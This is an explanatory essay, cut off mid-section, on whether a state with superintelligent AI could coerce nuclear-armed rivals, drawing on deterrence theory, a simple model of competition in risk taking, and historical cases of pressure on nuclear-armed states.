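# Could a state with superintelligent AI coerce nuclear-armed rivals?

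## What does nuclear deterrence protect, and what does it leave open?

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack, or some other unwelcome act, by giving the other side reason to expect a nuclear response. The nine nuclear-armed states differ enormously in wealth and conventional strength, yet the stronger ones have found it hard to coerce the weaker. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the example of the United States and Russia in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. But Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war over any issue it cares about enough, which limits what the United States can force Russia to concede.

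Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, conclude that while deterrence lasts, a state with much better AI would gain a great deal economically and militarily but could not simply dictate to a nuclear-armed rival. If AI undid deterrence, they think the state perhaps could. The value of a lead in AI therefore depends heavily on what a nuclear arsenal protects, and that protection has gaps.

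### Deterring and compelling

To deter a state is to persuade it not to do something. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, distinguishes deterrence by denial, in which the defender threatens to make the attack fail, from deterrence by punishment, in which the defender threatens to hurt the attacker whether or not the attack succeeds. Nuclear deterrence works almost entirely by punishment. A missile submarine cannot hold a border or keep malware out of a power grid. Its crew can only retaliate, so deterrence depends heavily on whether the aggressor believes that the order to fire would come.

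To compel a state is to make it do something it would rather not do, such as withdraw from a province, scrap a weapons programme or change its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz use "coercion" for both deterring and compelling. Many other writers use it only for compelling, and that is what it means in the question of whether a state with superintelligent AI could coerce a nuclear-armed rival.

Compelling a government is generally harder than deterring it. A deterred government carries on as before and can deny that it ever meant to act, while a compelled one has to give way publicly, an embarrassment leaders try hard to avoid.

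Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear weapons help their owners compel other states. In 2017, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used statistics and case studies and found little evidence that the weapons are useful beyond self-defence, because threats to launch them for offensive gain are so hard to believe. Matthew Kroenig and others think such threats can work. Schwartz and Horowitz caution that much of the evidence comes from case studies and observational statistics, which are weak at isolating causes. Their own survey experiments asked British MPs and members of the public to consider a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia. Explicit nuclear threats made respondents more willing to give in than vague ones did. This gives Kroenig's side some support, though answering a survey is very different from governing in a crisis.

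The dispute has little bearing on the defensive value of an arsenal, since nuclear weapons do appear to deter major nuclear attacks on their owner's homeland. If the sceptics are right, a state with superior AI would gain little from making nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed rival and would need another source of leverage.

### Why survival matters more than numbers

An arsenal deters only if enough of it would still work after an enemy's first strike to deliver a devastating nuclear response. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. While two rivals both have it, a first strike by either would be suicidal.

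Even a large nuclear arsenal does not guarantee deterrence, and a small one may not deter at all, because an attack could destroy the weapons before they are used. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958), a strategist at the RAND Corporation, responded to the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would almost certainly never arrive. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater, he estimated that each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the huge attack that the Soviet Union could direct at them. Any planes that happened to be airborne and armed would still have to get past an alert air defence. Much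 bigger forces can also be vulnerable, because one old atomic bomb might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground.

Wohlstetter listed six requirements for a retaliatory force. It must operate affordably in peacetime without too many accidents or false alarms. It must survive an enemy attack. Its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and communicate that decision. The weapons must then reach enemy territory, get through active defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation.

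The losses at these hurdles multiply. If an attack destroyed 95 per cent of a hypothetical force of 300 warheads, half of the surviving crews received their orders, and missile defences stopped half of what those crews launched, about four warheads would arrive (300 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.75). The attacker would have stopped almost 99 per cent of the arsenal and could still lose several cities.

Governments work hard to keep the surviving fraction high. Submarines are the hardest weapons platform to find. Seawater is almost opaque to radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern boats are so quiet that nuclear submarines sometimes collide underwater. Winter-Levy estimates that one boat can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine might be enough to deter an attack. Russia and China also use mobile launchers, large trucks that carry missiles along roads and hide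 under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. The United States does not, because the public would not accept nuclear weapons on its highways. Wohlstetter had already foreseen similar trouble over missile convoys in Europe.

Silos stay in one place, so an attacker knows where they are, but they are protected by concrete and steel, so it has to land a warhead very close to each one. Bombers can scatter to different airfields or take off before the attack arrives, but keeping them permanently in the air is expensive. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that a third of the bomber force was in the air and ready at any moment, but Wohlstetter worked out from congressional hearings that the average was about four per cent, including planes without bombs. Britain relies only on submarines, while the United States also maintains silo-based missiles and bombers, so that an enemy who found a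 way to destroy one kind of force would still face the other two.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani names three ways to defeat a second-strike force, each corresponding to one of Wohlstetter's hurdles. An attacker could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons before launch, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the networks that carry the launch order. Or it could build missile defences so good that the rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Analysts disagree about whether AI could make any of these possible.

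### Resolve and vital interests

A second-strike capability allows a state to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it does not make retaliation sensible. A government that fires at a rival that can also strike back risks its own destruction, a problem the political scientist Robert Jervis stressed in 1989. If both sides know this, it is not obvious why either should fear the other's threats.

Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of nuclear strategy, argued in the 1960s that nuclear war can become more likely without either side deciding on it. In a crisis, governments put forces on alert, move them closer together and delegate authority, and each step adds some risk that events will run out of control. The side less willing to keep running that risk backs down. Schelling called this a "competition in risk taking". As Winter-Levy summarises the view of Schelling and Jervis,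 contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the balance of nerves, or of resolve, meaning which side will run the higher risk of nuclear war and which side cares more about the outcome.

A nuclear arsenal best protects a state's vital interests, above all its territory and the survival of its regime. A government about to lose these has little left to lose by escalating. Its opponent knows this and usually has less at stake. A threat of nuclear war over a tariff or a fishing ground is hardly believable, so non-nuclear strength decides such disputes.

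Allies fall somewhere in between. The French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris". His doubt was reasonable, since an American nuclear response to an attack on France would have exposed American cities to destruction. A leading state that could not safely threaten its rival's homeland might therefore find it easier to pressure the rival's allies and client states.

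Outsiders cannot easily tell which interests a state considers vital. Every government gains by appearing to have many, so its rivals discount what it says. They learn the real limits partly by testing them, which is dangerous, and the limits may shift during the test.

### The stability-instability paradox

In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described another gap in the protection deterrence provides, now called the stability-instability paradox. If two rivals can each destroy the other no matter who strikes first, neither will start an all-out nuclear war. Each then has less reason to fear that a smaller fight will grow into one, and may feel freer to start a border clash, a proxy war or a campaign of sabotage. Snyder also held that nuclear weapons had modified the older balance of power without abolishing it, so armies and economies would still matter in disputes that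 nuclear threats do not cover.

The paradox is in tension with Schelling's account. A cautious state will avoid small fights if they could escalate to nuclear war, but without that risk the stronger side is free to use its strength. Some fights may carry the risk and others may not, and two governments may judge the same fight differently. A state with a long lead in AI would prefer a world in which small fights stay small, because its non-nuclear advantages would matter most there.

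It is far from certain that AI would bring about such a world. According to an essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, strategists will still need the paradox, along with other Cold War ideas, but escalation in an AI-saturated contest is likely to become harder to predict, with states stumbling into it in ways they did not foresee. If so, both the leading state and its target could misjudge which of the leading state's actions were safely below the nuclear threshold.

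### Superintelligence and decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades but do not qualify, because they excel only at chess. In a contest between states, the relevant domains are those that contribute to economic and military power, including science, engineering, planning, hacking and persuasion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, uses a similar definition. It adds that such a system would matter militarily less for any one weapon than for speeding up all later military innovation.

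Nobody has built a superintelligence as of late 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in engineering new AI systems, and that this is arguably an early stage of a cycle in which AI speeds up its own improvement. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts collectively gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have come down quickly since. Many observers now expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at most cognitive tasks, within a decade, and a few maintain that it is already here. Tests of AI capabilities remain imprecise, so two governments could honestly disagree about which is ahead.

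Bostrom's other term is "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. He was writing about AI projects in general, whether or not they belonged to states, and he took the possibility seriously largely because of timing. Suppose a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. After nine months, the system itself drives most of its further improvement, and progress is much faster in the remaining three. When the project finishes, a rival six months behind will still be three months short of that turning point. Bostrom supposes that the leader could use the resulting enormous gap in capability to disable the competing projects and make its control permanent.

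That last step is the doubtful one against nuclear-armed states. A lead in intelligence speeds up thinking, but three months is very little time to manufacture anything. A superintelligent system might design a sensor network for the world's oceans in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build it and put it in the water. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon among the sceptics who stress such delays. Fearon also argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, even attempts by a superintelligence.

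The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that an advantage is decisive only relative to circumstances, so technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might be insufficient today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant state might have to be safe from every attack that others could mount, now or later. The large nuclear powers can already devastate one another, but none of them dominates the rest.

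Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a decisive strategic advantage for a state as the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. To gain this advantage, they argue, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level. Many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once, and they find it "not at all clear" that this will be possible. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly makes a decisive military advantage depend on superintelligence undermining a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

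Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this passage alongside his claim that a lead of mere months could be enough. These are forecasts about machines that do not exist. For them to come true, the leader would have to turn superior thinking into working hardware, or into a method that needs no new hardware, before its rivals adapted.

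### Around the arsenal, or through it

A leading state would not need complete domination to get its way on many issues. Hendrycks and colleagues separate two tiers of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence remained intact. Their examples are a cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. With a "strategic monopoly" on power, the nuclear balance itself would collapse and one state would control the fate of its rivals. Their examples of this tier are sensors that make the ocean transparent and expose submarines, the ability to locate every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that eliminates the rival's ability to strike back. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest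 that a sole possessor of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. That comparison fits only a strategic monopoly, because the Aztecs had no means of striking Spain.

The two tiers correspond to two routes that a leader might take. It could go around the arsenal, using economic, cyber and information power without ever giving the target a good reason to launch. This route depends throughout on the target's judgement, because the target still has its weapons and decides what is worth a nuclear risk. Or the leader could neutralise the arsenal, which would make the target's reasons matter much less. This route depends on the leader's own engineering and intelligence, and on its being sure enough of them to act. Partial success at neutralising the arsenal could also help with going around it, because a leader whose missile defences would stop most of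 a retaliatory strike might be bolder in a crisis over something smaller.

The cyberweapon in the first group of examples is less clearly subnuclear than it looks. An attack that wrecked a country's power, water and communications at once would leave its missiles intact. Its government might well conclude that its survival was at stake, which is when nuclear threats are most believable. If its military used some of the same networks, the government might also mistake the attack for the start of a first strike. Economic pressure that increased a little each year for a decade could eventually do as much damage, but the government would find it much harder to decide when to threaten nuclear war over it.

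## How could a nuclear-armed state be coerced without provoking a nuclear reply?

The argument that superintelligence could let a leader get around a rival's nuclear arsenal, the bypass argument for short, has four premises:

1. The leader gains overwhelming non-nuclear power, through its economy, its conventional forces, and its skill at hacking and persuasion.
2. It can apply that power in steps that never justify a nuclear launch.
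3. The steps add up to control over the target's vital interests.
4. The target cannot credibly threaten nuclear war over any single step.

If all four are true, the target could lose its territory or its government without ever using its arsenal.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine what a country could do if it alone had artificial general intelligence. It might fly millions of combat drones, each with the skill of an ace pilot, and use the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings against its enemies' cyber defences. This is a forecast, and nobody knows whether so large a lead is possible.

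The claim about credibility has better support. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the case of the sceptics of nuclear coercion, who make an exception only for a state whose own territory has come under significant, direct attack. Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States could not credibly threaten Russia with a nuclear strike over the invasion of Ukraine, because Americans had too little at stake to risk a Russian counterstrike.

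The remaining two premises are hard to satisfy together, because the leader needs a long list of things that the target would give up one at a time but would fight to keep if they were demanded all at once. Taking a large prize through a series of demands, each too small to fight over, is called salami tactics. Whether it would work against a nuclear-armed state depends on how much risk each side will accept for a small prize.

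### Who backs down first

A simple model describes Schelling's competition in risk taking. Let r be the risk of nuclear war that the confrontation has reached, N_T and N_L the losses that the target and the leader would suffer in that war, v the value of the disputed thing to the target, and g the leader's gain from getting it. The target resists while

r × N_T < v

and the leader presses while

r × N_L < g.

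The risk grows as the confrontation continues, and the side that reaches its limit first gives way.

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real state. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, the target values its vital interests at 200, and the leader would gain 50 by openly taking control of them. The target will tolerate a risk of nuclear war of up to 20 per cent (200 ÷ 1,000), and the leader only 5 per cent (50 ÷ 1,000). Once the risk passes 5 per cent, the leader gives up and the target keeps what it has.

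Now suppose the leader demands only a small part of the stake, worth 2 to the target and 5 to the leader. The target's limit is 0.2 per cent and the leader's is 0.5 per cent, so the target gives way. After a hundred such demands, the target has lost the whole stake of 200 without ever having enough reason to hold out.

A hundred gains of 5 make 500, ten times what the leader would get by taking everything openly. These figures are consistent only if open seizure would bring the leader losses that small steps would not. Such losses are plausible, because an ultimatum would frighten other states into arming or forming alliances, and the leader would end up with a hostile country to run. Losses of 450 would reduce the gain from open seizure to 50.

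Dividing the prize into smaller demands does not by itself help the leader. If the leader's 50 were spread evenly over a hundred slices, each would be worth 0.5 to it. It would tolerate a 0.05 per cent risk of nuclear war over each slice, while the target would tolerate 0.2 per cent, so the leader would lose every small contest as it lost the large one. When both sides would lose equally in a nuclear war, the side that cares more about a particular demand wins, whatever the size of that loss. Salami tactics therefore work only if the leader can find many demands that matter more to it than to the target.

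The small risks also accumulate. The danger stays low if the target always concedes at once, but if each of the hundred confrontations reaches a 0.3 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of at least one such war is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰). Neither side would have accepted a risk that high in a single contest over the whole stake.

### What AI would have to change

To win the open contest over the target's vital interests, the leader needs a higher limit than the target. With the other numbers unchanged, it can get one by lowering v below 50, raising g above 200, or lowering N_L below 250.

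A larger economy alone does none of these things. If the leader's output grew tenfold, the target's warheads could still destroy the same cities, and the target would care about its territory as much as before. A richer leader might even be more cautious, since it would have more to lose. Wealth starts to matter when the leader spends it on something that does at least one of these things.

| What the leader uses | What it would have to change |
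|---|---|
| A larger economy, by itself | None of the terms |
| Payments, or control of goods the target needs | v, by compensating the target for conceding or making it costly to hold out |
| Conventional overmatch | Which side has to raise r, and the chance that holding out succeeds |
| Cyber operations | The cost of holding out, or r, if the target cannot tell whom to confront |
| Persuasion | v, as the target's leaders and public see it |
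| Missile defence or a disarming strike | N_L |

Conventional overmatch means non-nuclear forces so superior that the other side cannot expect to stop them. A state with this advantage can seize an island or a strait quickly, while the risk of nuclear war is still low, rather than threaten a damaging fight and hope that the target gives in. The target must then either accept the loss or raise that risk itself.

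Overmatch also gives the target less reason to resist. In the model, a target that outlasts the leader keeps what it was defending. If the target instead thinks it has only a one-in-five chance of keeping it, the value of its stake falls from 200 to 40 and its limit falls from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, just below the leader's.

Overwhelming military superiority would be most useful in places that neither side considers home. Goldstein and Salib describe a convention that nuclear powers neither use nor threaten to use nuclear weapons in proxy wars, so the side with stronger conventional forces can generally expect to win. They think a state with a monopoly on advanced AI might start such wars with impunity. This could make wars much more frequent without greatly raising the risk of all-out nuclear war, as long as the AI-leading state did not invade a country whose nuclear arsenal was still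 intact.

### Taiwan as a test case

Suppose the United States had superintelligence and China did not, and Washington wanted Beijing to accept Taiwan's independence. AI-run American factories could produce drones, missiles and uncrewed submarines for years, until China's armed forces could not realistically win a war around the island. No single shipment would give Beijing enough reason to start a war. Propaganda could try to persuade Chinese officials, officers and scholars that a war over Taiwan would end in a humiliating defeat. Deniable sabotage could slow Chinese industry and military research, so that the gap kept widening. If all this succeeded, China's elite would already have decided not to fight by the time Taiwan declared independence.

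The military and persuasive parts of this plan would support each other. Chinese generals would be much easier to convince that they would lose if it were true, because their own war games would keep confirming it. Persuading them that Taiwan does not matter would be harder, because Chinese governments have taught the opposite for decades.

China regards Taiwan as its own territory, so it might be more willing to risk nuclear war over Taiwan than over most other issues. Its 2005 Anti-Secession Law provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, so a formal declaration of independence would be an obvious moment for China to act, even if little changed in practice. A cautious American government might stop just short of a declaration and settle for a Taiwan that was independent in everything but name. However, China has long pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. It could abandon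 the pledge in a crisis, but until then it would be hard for China to make an explicit nuclear threat over Taiwan.

The build-up would also be easy to see. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says a rival might never notice AI that processes existing intelligence better, but can watch and respond to industrial projects such as filling the ocean with sensors. A huge fleet of drones around Taiwan would be an industrial project of this kind. China would have years to prepare, and might decide to fight before the American advantage became complete. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power as a cause of war.

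### Treating many demands as one

A target can counter salami tactics by considering the demands together. If it expects the other ninety-nine demands to follow, it has 200 at stake in the first one. Patell and Guest say that rivals of a state with powerful AI could consider the risk of nuclear escalation worth taking to avoid an existential threat to their sovereignty. A government that saw this threat in the early demands could decide to take that risk before it had lost much.

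Even a slight suspicion that conceding would lead to further losses would be enough to make the target hold out. Suppose that conceding a slice worth 2 raises the chance of losing the remaining 198 by p. The target's stake is then 2 + 198p, which exceeds the leader's stake of 5 once p is greater than about 1.5 per cent.

But the leader can look ahead too. If this step makes ninety-nine further gains more likely, it is worth more than 5 to the leader, and the leader's limit rises. If the later steps would be as quiet and profitable as the first, the leader still wins. So besides recognising the pattern, the target has to convince other states that the demands form a single campaign. The leader then faces the same alarm and opposition as if it had demanded everything at once, and the contest returns to 20 per cent against 5 per cent, which the target wins.

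A state facing a series of small demands will find it difficult to decide when to threaten war, because a rival that wants one concession starts with the same demand as a rival that wants everything. A government that threatens war over the third demand may look hysterical to its allies and its own public, while one that waits for the sixtieth may already have given up ports, friendly officials or sources of intelligence it needed to resist. The decision is easier when there is an obvious place to stop, such as a border or the terms of a treaty, but economic dependence and influence over the media usually lack one.

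The leader's promises also matter. A target could safely concede a minor point if it knew the leader would stop there, but each concession leaves the leader stronger and better placed to ask for more. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let states make binding commitments, which could help with both cooperation and coercive diplomacy. If a leader could prove that it would stop, it would get small concessions more easily, but it would also give up its chance of taking the rest.

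The target could instead try to commit itself in advance to a nuclear response by automating it. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, automation might make nuclear threats more believable where they ordinarily lack credibility. In principle, a target could use it to defend things that no human leader would start a nuclear war over. Its survival would then depend on a machine telling a real violation from a false alarm.

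### Unpredictable thresholds

In the model, both sides know v and g exactly, which no government does. A leader's decision to escalate depends on how secure the regime feels, on domestic politics, and sometimes on personal honour. A government might tolerate years of economic damage and then react violently to an insult, and it may not know its own limit until it reaches it.

A leader using salami tactics therefore has to guess which steps are really small, and even occasional mistakes can cancel the gains. Suppose that each misjudged step carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, counted as a loss of 1,000. If the leader misjudged one step in twenty, the expected loss per step would be 5 (0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000), which equals the whole gain from a step.

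Superintelligence might help the leading state make fewer mistakes about how its target would react. A system that had read a government's internal messages and studied its leaders for years could probably predict their reactions better than any human analyst. But some of the most important reactions would be to situations nobody had faced before. The target might also change its habits or make itself harder to read once it suspected the leading state was predicting its behavior.

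The target's mistakes are a danger too. Rendall and colleagues describe a state that enters a confrontation without realising that secret cyberattacks have already compromised it. It might hold out where the model predicts it would concede, because it believes it can win. A leading state that relies on a hidden advantage always faces this problem, because the target won't know it should back down unless the advantage is revealed, and revealing it lets the target start to prepare.

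### Takeover without a clear moment

A target can group the demands together, or draw a line, only if it notices that someone is making demands. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, discusses a takeover in which the target might not notice. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, asks whether nuclear weapons would protect a country from a rival that controlled the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and doubts that anyone can be sure they would.

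One of his reasons is that powerful AI might undermine the arsenal itself, by finding submarines or interfering with the people and satellites on which deterrence depends. His other reason, a version of the bypass argument, is that surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, in a process that "never actually presents a clear moment where it's obvious what is going on". If so, there would be no point at which a nuclear response seemed appropriate.

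In the essay, Amodei writes that sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, read and make sense of the world's electronic communications, and compile a list of everyone who disagrees with a government. For propaganda, he imagines personal AI agents that get to know their users over years and gradually shape all their opinions. He sees early signs of this influence in people who have developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and in people who treat an AI as a girlfriend. These cases show that AI can strongly affect some individuals, but they are far from showing that a foreign power could use it to redirect a government.

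Unlike a target of salami tactics, which sees each demand and decides that it is not worth a war, the target in Amodei's scenario may never realise that it has a decision to make. In the model, v falls until the target no longer wants to resist, while r hardly rises. If the target's leaders sincerely came to want what the leading state wanted, that state would get its way, but it would be odd to call this coercion.

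A target could easily miss the early signs. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that a rival's technical progress is hard to judge, citing Sputnik in 1957 and the American shock at cheap, capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first Soviet nuclear test was easier to detect because British and American weather aircraft could collect radioactive traces on paper filters. Nothing comparable would reveal that a rival's AI had become much better at changing people's minds.

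Still, influencing a population falls far short of controlling a nuclear-armed state. Amodei discusses surveillance and propaganda mostly as tools that a government would use on its own citizens. To use them abroad, the leader would have to get its AI systems into the daily lives of people whose government has its own censors and counter-intelligence officers. China already blocks many foreign websites and apps. Amodei replies to such objections that countermeasures will work only for a country with comparably powerful AI. That may be true of detecting subtle propaganda or defending a network, but a government can ban foreign AI services without having any AI of its own, if it is willing to do without them.

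Control would also have to become visible eventually, when the target ceded a province, admitted foreign inspectors or stood down its missiles. Some officers and officials would presumably have escaped the persuasion, and these concessions would give them a clear point at which to respond. The takeover would be safe from a nuclear response only if they no longer had the authority to order one.

In a footnote, Amodei raises the cruder possibility that an attacker might simply call the target's bluff. He is not sure that the United States would use nuclear weapons to stop a drone swarm, even one with a substantial chance of conquering the country, because such an attack might seem worse than conventional war but less terrible than a nuclear strike. The doubt about how leaders would behave is real, but this looks like a weak way around deterrence. An invasion would give a government as clear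 a moment to retaliate as it could get, and the homeland is what nuclear threats protect best.

Amodei concedes that none of this may be feasible and that the nuclear deterrent may remain effective. But he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it, and argues that democracies should refuse to sell advanced chips to China. A modest chance of an undetected takeover would be enough to support that policy. He doesn't estimate how likely such a takeover is, so his essay gives reason to take the bypass argument seriously but doesn't show that the bypass would work.

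### A ceiling on coercion

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that nuclear weapons limit coercion, protecting the target's vital interests. Winter-Levy calls this limit an "upper bound". In the model, when both sides would lose equally in a nuclear war, the limit is where v equals g. Above that point, the target cares more about what is at stake than the leader does.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy was asked whether a state with superintelligent AI could coerce its nuclear peers through economic, informational or cyber channels. He agreed that new technologies might "route around" nuclear weapons, but called the record of sanctions, information operations and cyber operations against nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". He added that technological superiority does not reliably produce political control, since the United States had an enormous technological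 lead in both Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. Neither opponent had nuclear weapons, so turning military successes into control of a country can be hard even against a non-nuclear state.

Goldstein and Salib see a similar limit on coercion. They write that if the United States lost the race to advanced AI, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it would lose its power to police the world. For example, it could probably not make a credible nuclear threat over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

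None of these writers disputes that a nuclear-armed state can resist an open demand for its territory or its government. The bypass argument is about whether the leading state could get the same result while staying below the level of pressure that would provoke a nuclear reply. Winter-Levy's evidence counts against this possibility, but it comes from cases where ordinary tools were used and the targets could recognise the pressure. It is less relevant to a campaign that a superintelligence had designed to go unnoticed.

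The ceiling also depends on how much the leader and the target each want what is at stake. If a leader came to believe that a rival's AI programme threatened its own survival, g in the model could rise from 50 to 250, and the leader would tolerate a 25 per cent risk of nuclear war to shut the programme down. A target that valued the programme at 200 would give way when the risk reached 20 per cent, but both countries would already have run that risk.

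## What happened when stronger states pressed nuclear-armed ones?

No state has ever had the kind of lead assumed in the bypass argument. But strong states have pressed weaker nuclear-armed ones for decades with sanctions, export controls, armies and money, and the record gives some idea of what such pressure can achieve. The first case is a rival that did not yet have nuclear weapons and so should have been the easiest target.

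### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb. American leaders wanted Stalin to compromise over the postwar settlement, especially in Germany and Eastern Europe. The United States was also much richer. According to Paul Avey's chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, American output per person was at first about five times the Soviet Union's, though by 1949 the lead in total output had narrowed to less than three to one.

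The Americans applied nuclear pressure mostly by implication. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb. He came closest in July 1948, when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe after the Soviets had cut the land routes to West Berlin, but the planes had not been modified to carry atomic weapons. Truman later suggested in his memoirs that a nuclear threat had driven Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, but Perkovich (2017) points out in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* that he never made one.

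Stalin conceded very little. When foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, the Americans hoped the Soviet side would be more pliable but found it more stubborn. Stalin's policy was "tenacity and steadfastness", because he feared that any sign of weakness would invite further pressure. Eastern Europe stayed under Soviet control.

One reason is that the American nuclear arsenal was still weak. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and about fifty in 1948. Until mid-1948 it had only thirty to thirty-five aircraft that could deliver them, and these needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack after taking over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, no crew hit its target. American military planners concluded in May 1949 that even an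 atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

Stalin knew much of this. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, had told Moscow how few bombs existed, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Stalin could also threaten to overrun Western Europe. The Red Army had about 175 divisions, while in March 1949 the Western powers could muster roughly ten in Europe, and American planners expected to lose most of the continent within months of a war starting.

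The American nuclear monopoly made the Soviets more careful. They left Iran, stopped asking for an occupation zone in Japan, dropped their demands on Turkey, and accepted defeat when the Western airlift got around the Berlin blockade. Avey attributes this restraint partly to American nuclear weapons, though he admits there is little direct evidence that Stalin considered a possible American nuclear response when he decided on the blockade. The bomb seems to have helped stop the Soviet Union from taking more, but not to have made it give anything back.

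The American nuclear monopoly is evidence against expecting a technological breakthrough to bring quick political control. The United States had a revolutionary weapon, but needed years to produce enough bombs, aircraft and trained crews to threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union. By the time it had 170 bombs, the Soviet Union had tested its own. However, the Americans never seriously tried to use the monopoly for coercion, so the case is better evidence of how long a lead takes to become usable than of what a determined government could have done with it.

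### Moscow against Beijing in 1969

A closer match for the bypass argument's leader and target came twenty years later, when the Soviet Union had roughly ten thousand warheads and China had a few dozen, which it could barely deliver. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Moscow wanted to end the fighting and get Beijing to negotiate over the border, so it massed troops in the region and let other governments know it was considering an attack on Chinese nuclear sites.

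China's leaders took this seriously enough to leave Beijing for a time and agree to talks. They did not give up the territory, and China eventually kept the island. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) counts the episode among only three plausible successes for nuclear threats since 1945. Sechser and Fuhrmann also concede that the threat worked, but call the Soviet victory "feeble". The Soviet Union used its enormous arsenal to force China, which had a very small one, into negotiations, but it gained little else.

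### Sanctions on North Korea

The United States has demanded for decades that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons programme. The American economy is several hundred times larger than North Korea's. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the UN Security Council made the same demand, with China and Russia voting in favour. In 2016 and 2017 the Council banned most of North Korea's main exports, including coal, seafood and textiles, and limited its oil imports. North Korea's recorded exports fell by well over 80 per cent in 2018.

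This did get Kim Jong Un to negotiate. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the United States lifted the most damaging sanctions. Donald Trump wanted more, and the talks failed. North Korea kept building warheads, and in 2022 it passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible.

Sanctions can do enormous damage and still fail if the government is told to give up something it thinks it needs to survive. Kim could pass most of the hardship on to his people, who had no way to remove him. Neighbouring China, which did not want his regime to collapse, accounted for more than nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade and enforced the sanctions unevenly. From 2023 Russia bought North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, and in 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

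Nuclear weapons did not free North Korea from the sanctions either. In 2013 it threatened a pre-emptive nuclear attack unless the Security Council dropped them and the United States and South Korea curtailed their military exercises. Perkovich lists this among the failures of nuclear coercion that Sechser and Fuhrmann examined. The record therefore supports the bypass argument's premise that a leading state can apply severe pressure without provoking a nuclear launch, but not its premise that such pressure gives that state control over its target.

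### Sanctions on Russia since 2022

Russia is a harder target because it produces its own food and energy and has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. When it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies demanded that it withdraw. Their combined economies were more than twenty times the size of Russia's. They froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut major banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging network, and stopped selling it advanced chips and aircraft parts. Later they refused to ship or insure Russian oil sold above a price cap.

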